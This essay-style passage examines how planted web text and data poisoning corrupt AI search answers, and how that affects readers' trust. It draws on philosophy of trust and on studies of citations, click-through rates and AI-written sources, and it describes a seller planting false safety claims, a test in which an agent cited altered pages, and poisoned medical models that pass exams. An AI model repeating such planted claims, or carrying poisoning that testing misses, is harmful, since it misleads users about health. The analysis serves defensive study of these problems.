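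Patil and colleagues advise hospitals to test for planted misinformation, check the origin of retrieved text, and validate a system again whenever its model, instructions or document store changes. They acknowledge that vendors release new features faster than most hospitals can evaluate them, and suggest that institutions share the work. Repeated validation is feasible when a system draws on a fixed drug reference, but an assistant that searches the live web may retrieve pages today that last month's test didn't cover.

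## Which kinds of trust corrupted inputs undermine

A hospital can test an assistant before its staff use it, but a shopper who asks about ashwagandha at home can't inspect the training data or repeat the search without the planted pages. The shopper has to depend on other people to make those checks. Philosophers have described several kinds of dependence on other people, and planted text damages some kinds more than others.

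### Reliance, trust and experts

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they were relying on his routine, not on any concern for them. Trust, in Baier's account, is reliance on someone's good will. The person who trusts accepts that the other could harm them but doesn't expect it.

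In one of her examples, customers learn that someone has deliberately poisoned food in their local shop, but they have nowhere else to buy food. They go on relying on the shop, though they now count on security guards to scare off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits. They may still trust the shopkeeper not to want them harmed, but they have lost a trust in strangers that most of them had never noticed.

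Trust can also be limited to one thing. Baier suggests analysing trust as "A trusts B with C", where C is something A cares about and B has some freedom in how to look after it. The shopper might trust an assistant's developer to choose good sources but not to keep medical records private.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asked how people can rationally believe claims they have no evidence for themselves, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He answers that one person, B, can have good reasons to believe that another, A, has good reasons to believe the claim. B's reasons are about A, usually that A has carried out the necessary inquiry, which B may be unable to repeat or even understand. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects the idea that B then has no evidence for the claim, but agrees that depending on experts is important.

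Hardwig adds that a chain of such appeals is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. He also thinks laypeople can spot only the most obvious frauds by themselves, and otherwise have to check one expert by asking another.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, looks for evidence that a layperson could use to choose between experts. He compares the layperson to a juror who didn't see a crime but can find out whether a witness was there and how good the witness's eyesight is. Such evidence can also remove a reason to believe someone. In another example, a driver resting with closed eyes hears a person describe the passing cars and has no reason to doubt the descriptions until the driver looks up and sees that the speaker is blindfolded and facing the wrong way.

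### Whom the shopper trusts

An AI assistant might tell a shopper that trials have found no risk from daily use of a product, and link to a forum thread where the seller posted that claim under a false name. The shopper could be trusting the model, its developer, the forum or the person who wrote the comment.

Baier's account of trust applies to a language model only if the model can have good will towards its users. Someone who doubts this can still rely on the model, as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walk to tell the time. The developer is much like a shopkeeper, in that a user may trust it not to want its customers harmed and separately rely on its commercial interest in keeping bad sources out.

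The forum's owners don't promise that its comments are true, although shoppers may assume they do if the forum's name is familiar. The seller's honesty matters most, but the shopper doesn't know the seller is involved. Baier allows for this kind of trust. She notes that people trust total strangers to give honest directions, and that people can trust unconsciously.

A hallucinated answer may disappoint the shopper, but only a planted one is meant to mislead. Even then, the shopper will probably blame the assistant or its developer, because they are the only parties the shopper can see.

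### Trust that an answer is accurate

People commonly judge an assistant by its record. If it was right on 19 of the last 20 questions the shopper could check, the shopper has some reason to believe the next answer. This reasoning assumes that the next question resembles the earlier ones. Even without an attack, that assumption is imperfect, since models are less reliable on obscure subjects. It fails under attack because the attacker chooses which question to corrupt. The seller has no interest in what the assistant reports about capital cities or train times, so correct answers on those subjects are no evidence that the answer about the seller's capsules is uncorrupted.

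Planted text also breaks Hardwig's chain, because when a model repeats a trial that a seller invented, nobody at the end of the chain has studied the question. When a model repeats an out-of-date review article, somebody did study it, even if later research overturned the result.

If the shopper later finds out who wrote the comment, the discovery removes the reason for believing the claim without proving it false, like the blindfold in Goldman's example. Daily ashwagandha could still be safe even though the seller made up the trial.

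### Trust that a citation supports the answer

A citation normally gives readers some assurance because it lets them catch mistakes typical of hallucination, such as a dead link or a page that doesn't contain the claim.

A planted claim passes a citation check because the link works and the page contains the claim. When the Cornell Tech team altered pages that research agents would read, one agent cited the altered page every time it received it. A reader who followed that link only to confirm that the page matched the report would become more confident in a false claim. To catch the manipulation, the reader would have to ask who wrote the text and how they could know it was true.

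Readers often can't tell from a site's name who wrote the material on it. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), an audit of AI search tools, found that the second most cited site, after Wikipedia, was an archive of research papers run by the US National Institutes of Health. The audit classes the archive as a government source. The government hosts the papers, but most of their authors work elsewhere. A planted comment on a well-known forum similarly benefits from a reputation that its author did nothing to earn.

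### Trust that agreement is confirmation

A cautious shopper might put the question to three assistants and feel reassured when they agree. Suppose each is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and that before asking, the shopper considers yes and no equally likely. All three answer yes. If their errors are independent, each answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so

odds of yes = 1 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1

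which is a probability of 729/730, or 99.9%. If all three copied one page that is right 90% of the time, the second and third answers add nothing, and the probability is 90%.

The shopper usually won't know which of these is the case. Let c be the chance that all three copied the same page. The probability that yes is right is then

[0.9c + 0.729(1 − c)] / [0.9c + 0.729(1 − c) + 0.1c + 0.001(1 − c)]

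where 0.729 and 0.001 are the chances that three independent assistants are all right or all wrong.

| How the assistants came to agree | Probability that yes is right |
|---|---|
| Independently | 99.9% |
| 10% chance that they copied one page | 98.6% |
| 50% chance that they copied one page | 94.2% |
| They certainly copied one page, written in good faith | 90% |
| They certainly copied one page, whose author would have written yes regardless | 50% |

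Even a 10% chance of copying raises the risk of a wrong answer about tenfold, from 0.14% to 1.4%. The bottom row applies to planted text. A seller would publish the claim that the capsules are safe whether or not it was true, so finding it on the page shouldn't make the shopper any more confident that they're safe. The assistants' usual 90% accuracy doesn't help here, because it was measured on questions where nobody was trying to influence them.

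How often assistants use the same pages is uncertain. Allaham and Diakopoulos collected separate lists of sources from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The lists total 27,264 addresses, of which 26,266 are distinct, so at most 998 addresses, or about 4%, can appear on more than one list. This low overlap is encouraging for questions about politics, health and the environment, where many pages compete.

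It is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, though. One page can have several addresses, for instance when an assistant adds a tracking tag to its links. Different pages can carry the same text, as sites in the Pravda network do. The companies may also have trained their models on the same crawls. And when only one page covers a subject, as with a new brand of capsules, every assistant that searches for the subject is likely to find that page.

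A source can also be another AI system's answer. The audit found 28 cited pages from Factually, a self-described "AI-powered research tool". If an assistant cites such a page, the shopper may count two independent opinions when both depend on the same earlier text.

### Trust that testing would have exposed a fault

Passing a test is evidence against a fault only if a faulty system would probably have failed. Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 1% of questions, scattered at random. A test of 300 randomly chosen questions has about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. But if every wrong answer concerns one brand of capsules, a test that doesn't mention that brand will find none of them, however many questions it includes.

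An eye test helps Goldman's juror judge a witness because eyesight is much the same whatever the witness is looking at. A poisoned model is more like a witness with excellent eyesight whom someone has bribed to lie about one defendant. The medical models that Alber and colleagues poisoned did as well as clean ones on standard exams. Those scores were still good evidence of general medical knowledge, but they could not show whether anyone had tampered with the models.

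### Trust that the developer controls the system

Readers have some reason to think a developer controls what its assistant says. The company trained the model and wrote its instructions, and it loses customers if the answers are bad. Companies encourage this belief. For example, Google tells users in its explanation of its AI summaries that "high quality web results" significantly reduce hallucinations and inaccuracies.

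Planted text gives outsiders a share of that control. A hidden instruction can change which warnings appear in an answer, and a false note can make an assistant favour one company for weeks. In Baier's terms, "A trusts B with C", the shopper trusted the developer with the choice of sources, and the developer in effect passed part of that choice to anyone who could get a page into the search results. The shopper can still believe that the developer means no harm, but has less reason to rely on its precautions.

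Tighter control over training data would restore some of that reliance. But when a developer blocks forums or removes whole topics, as Tilde did with Russian text about war and history, readers have to trust its judgement about what to leave out.

### How references affect readers' trust

Researchers have begun to measure how readers respond to AI answers, but they have mostly studied ordinary answers and errors. Li and Aral (2025) ran the largest experiment discussed here, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They randomly assigned 4,927 US adults to six groups of about 800. Everyone read answers from Google's AI Overviews to the same nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed, from 1 to 7, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings after reversing the one for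 bias.

The answers were worded the same in every group. The table shows how each design changed the average rating compared with the plain AI answer.

| What participants saw | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Reference links | +0.091 |
| A label presenting the text as ordinary search results | +0.043 |
| The share of other users who supposedly found the answer helpful | +0.018 |
| An explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 |
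| Coloured highlighting to show how certain the AI was | −0.157 |

References raised ratings slightly, by the equivalent of about one participant in 11 giving a rating one point higher. In a stricter check, Li and Aral repeatedly reshuffled people among the groups and found that a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The figure was 27% for the ordinary-search label, so the main finding, that people trust AI search less than traditional search, is uncertain.

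*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that citations significantly raised users' trust in a chatbot's answers. It cautions that people who report more trust don't necessarily rely on the system more.

Li and Aral then tested whether faulty references lowered trust. For each participant in the references group, they picked three questions at random from seven of the nine and replaced one link in each answer with a faulty one. Trust was 0.021 points lower for those answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants whose first answer had a faulty link didn't trust that answer or the later ones noticeably less, although people spent the most time on the first question.

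In the experiment, a single bad link didn't noticeably reduce trust in an otherwise unchanged answer. This is a narrower finding than the paper's conclusion that references build trust "even when they are hallucinated, invalid or broken". The evidence is much stronger for broken links, used for five questions, than for links to irrelevant pages, used for two. For irrelevant pages, the data are consistent with anything from a fall in trust of about 0.14 points to a rise of about 0.12, a wider range than the whole effect of adding references.

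One result comes closer to showing that references can make people trust a wrong answer. Li and Aral left two questions out of their test of faulty links because Google's answers to them contained errors. The answer about fighting inflation included measures for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article whose title mentioned deflation. References significantly raised trust in that answer. They had a significant effect on only three of the nine questions, so the result could be partly due to chance, but participants evidently weren't using the references to find the error.

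The errors in these answers were Google's, and the researchers broke the links themselves. Nobody had poisoned the answers. A planted claim would come with a working link to a page that contained it, so readers would see even fewer signs that something was wrong.

### How many readers follow the links

Participants in an experiment know that someone will ask for their opinion, so they may read more carefully than they would at home. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) describes what people did in ordinary browsing. In March 2025 the centre recorded the browsing of 900 US adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches. It repeated each search in April to see whether an AI summary appeared, and 18% produced one.

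| What users did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025) reports that Google called the study's method flawed and its searches unrepresentative. Some caution is reasonable, because Pew collected at most three links from each summary and may have missed clicks on others. The summaries Pew saw in April may also have differed from those users saw in March.

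The most important objection is that Pew compared different searches. AI summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. People who ask questions may be less likely to click whether or not a summary appears, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference in click rates between 15% and 8%. None of these objections makes it likely that many people check the sources, because even if the true rate were ten times the measured 1%, only one visit in ten would lead to a cited page.

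Readers who rarely click through to an AI assistant's sources aren't necessarily careless. Most people who ask a pharmacist a question don't look up the pharmacist's sources, and Hardwig argues that someone who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* raises the question of whether a person who monitors someone beyond a certain point still trusts them. But Hardwig's argument applies only when people have good reasons to think the source knows the subject. A reader who never sees who wrote the page the assistant used has few such reasons apart from the assistant's reputation.

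Li and Aral's data give some idea of who is exposed. Of their participants in 2024, 85% had used generative AI, and 63% of those had used it to look for information. Frequent users and people with degrees trusted AI search more than others did. This may mean that experience builds trust or that people who already trust a tool use it more. Health questions are also among those most likely to get an AI answer. When Li and Aral ran 11,372 real search queries through Google, 51% of the health queries returned AI results, compared with 5% of the shopping queries.

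### What readers would find if they did

Allaham and Diakopoulos examined whether the pages cited in AI answers were written by AI. They asked the public versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment. The tools cited 26,266 different sources, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, classed about 16% of those as AI-written.

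The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. At one point the paper gives the overall share as about one in five, which doesn't match its counts.

The researchers regard 16% as a minimum. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. The 31% figure assumes that AI wrote all 105, which the team couldn't confirm. The human texts all dated from before 2022, so the test doesn't show how Pangram treats recent pages that a person wrote and then polished with an AI tool.

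AI-written pages aren't necessarily false, let alone planted. A health charity may use a chatbot to draft an accurate page, and the seller in the example could write a false comment by hand. But the audit shows that a link may not lead to anyone who has examined the evidence. Readers would also struggle to recognise AI-written pages, since the researchers checked 200 of the pages Pangram had flagged and found no disclosure of AI use on any of them.

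About one in nine health answers cited no source. Those answers may have come from what the model learned in training, in which case the reader cannot find out who wrote the text behind them.

### Believing falsehoods and doubting sound answers

Planted text can harm readers who believe its false claim, and also readers who hear about the manipulation and stop believing true answers. The shopper could take ashwagandha every day because of the seller's comment. Another shopper, who has read that companies manipulate AI answers, could ignore a correct warning about liver injury.

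The evidence that people believe planted claims is incomplete. Some experiments have measured how often planted text changes an AI's answer, and others have measured how readers respond to AI answers in general. None of the reader studies described here gave people a poisoned answer and then asked what they believed. This gap matters because readers may not believe everything an assistant tells them. A reader who already knows about the liver warnings might reject the seller's claim however well the assistant presents it, but most readers would have nothing to check a claim about a new brand or an unfamiliar compound against.

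The evidence for unwarranted doubt is also indirect. In Li and Aral's experiment, people were less willing to share a text with a friend when they believed AI had produced it. The difference was 0.141 points on the seven-point scale and, unlike the difference in trust, it survived the stricter check. Since the words were identical, the participants were reacting to the label. Their reaction may have been reasonable, because facts about a speaker are evidence, as Goldman points out, and AI search makes errors. None of the participants had been told about poisoning, so the result doesn't show how news of it would affect them. Alyukov and colleagues are concerned that exaggerated reports of propaganda reduce trust in reliable media. This is a reason to take the harm of unwarranted doubt seriously, but their concern rests on research into disinformation generally.

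Calibrated trust, which matches a source's reliability, would avoid both harms. A warning improves calibration only if it lowers trust in false answers more than in true ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 answers in 1,000 rest on planted text. A general warning about AI might make readers reject a fifth of all answers, while a more specific warning might make them reject 80% of the corrupted answers and 2% of the sound ones.

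| | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted answers rejected, out of 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Sound answers rejected, out of 990 | 198 | About 20 |

The general warning leads readers to reject 99 sound answers for every false one. When corruption is rare, a warning has to be very selective to do more good than harm.

Li and Aral's highlighting is the closest thing to a warning in these studies. Some answers had only orange highlighting, which marked passages where the AI was supposedly unsure. Others also had green, which marked passages where it was supposedly confident. Trust was 0.338 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. The paper reports that both versions lowered trust. But if about half the answers each person saw had only orange, the published averages imply that the two-colour version hardly changed trust.

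People who saw the highlighting also spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who didn't, on a task that took less than a minute. They may have given up on an answer once they saw that the AI was unsure of it. That might be sensible in a paid survey, but someone deciding whether to take a supplement might behave differently.

Other signals changed trust even though they had no connection to accuracy. The researchers picked the "found this helpful" percentages at random, yet low percentages reduced trust by 0.213 points compared with high ones. An attacker who could buy favourable ratings might therefore gain trust as well as prominence. The explanation of how AI search works, covering both its benefits and drawbacks, had no effect on average but increased trust among people who had never used generative AI.

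These results show that warnings can lower trust, but the experiment wasn't designed to test whether they improve calibration. That would require giving people both true and false answers and comparing how much a warning changed their trust in each. Uncertainty highlighting may also not help against planted text, since a model that has read several pages repeating a false claim may be confident in it.

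A warning about the source could be more selective. A label stating that a claim comes only from the seller's own website would give the shopper the kind of evidence that Goldman's driver gets from seeing the blindfold. Answers based on medical sites wouldn't carry the label, so it needn't lower trust in general. The label would fail whenever the seller posts a comment under a false name, unless it also made clear that nobody had verified who wrote the comment.
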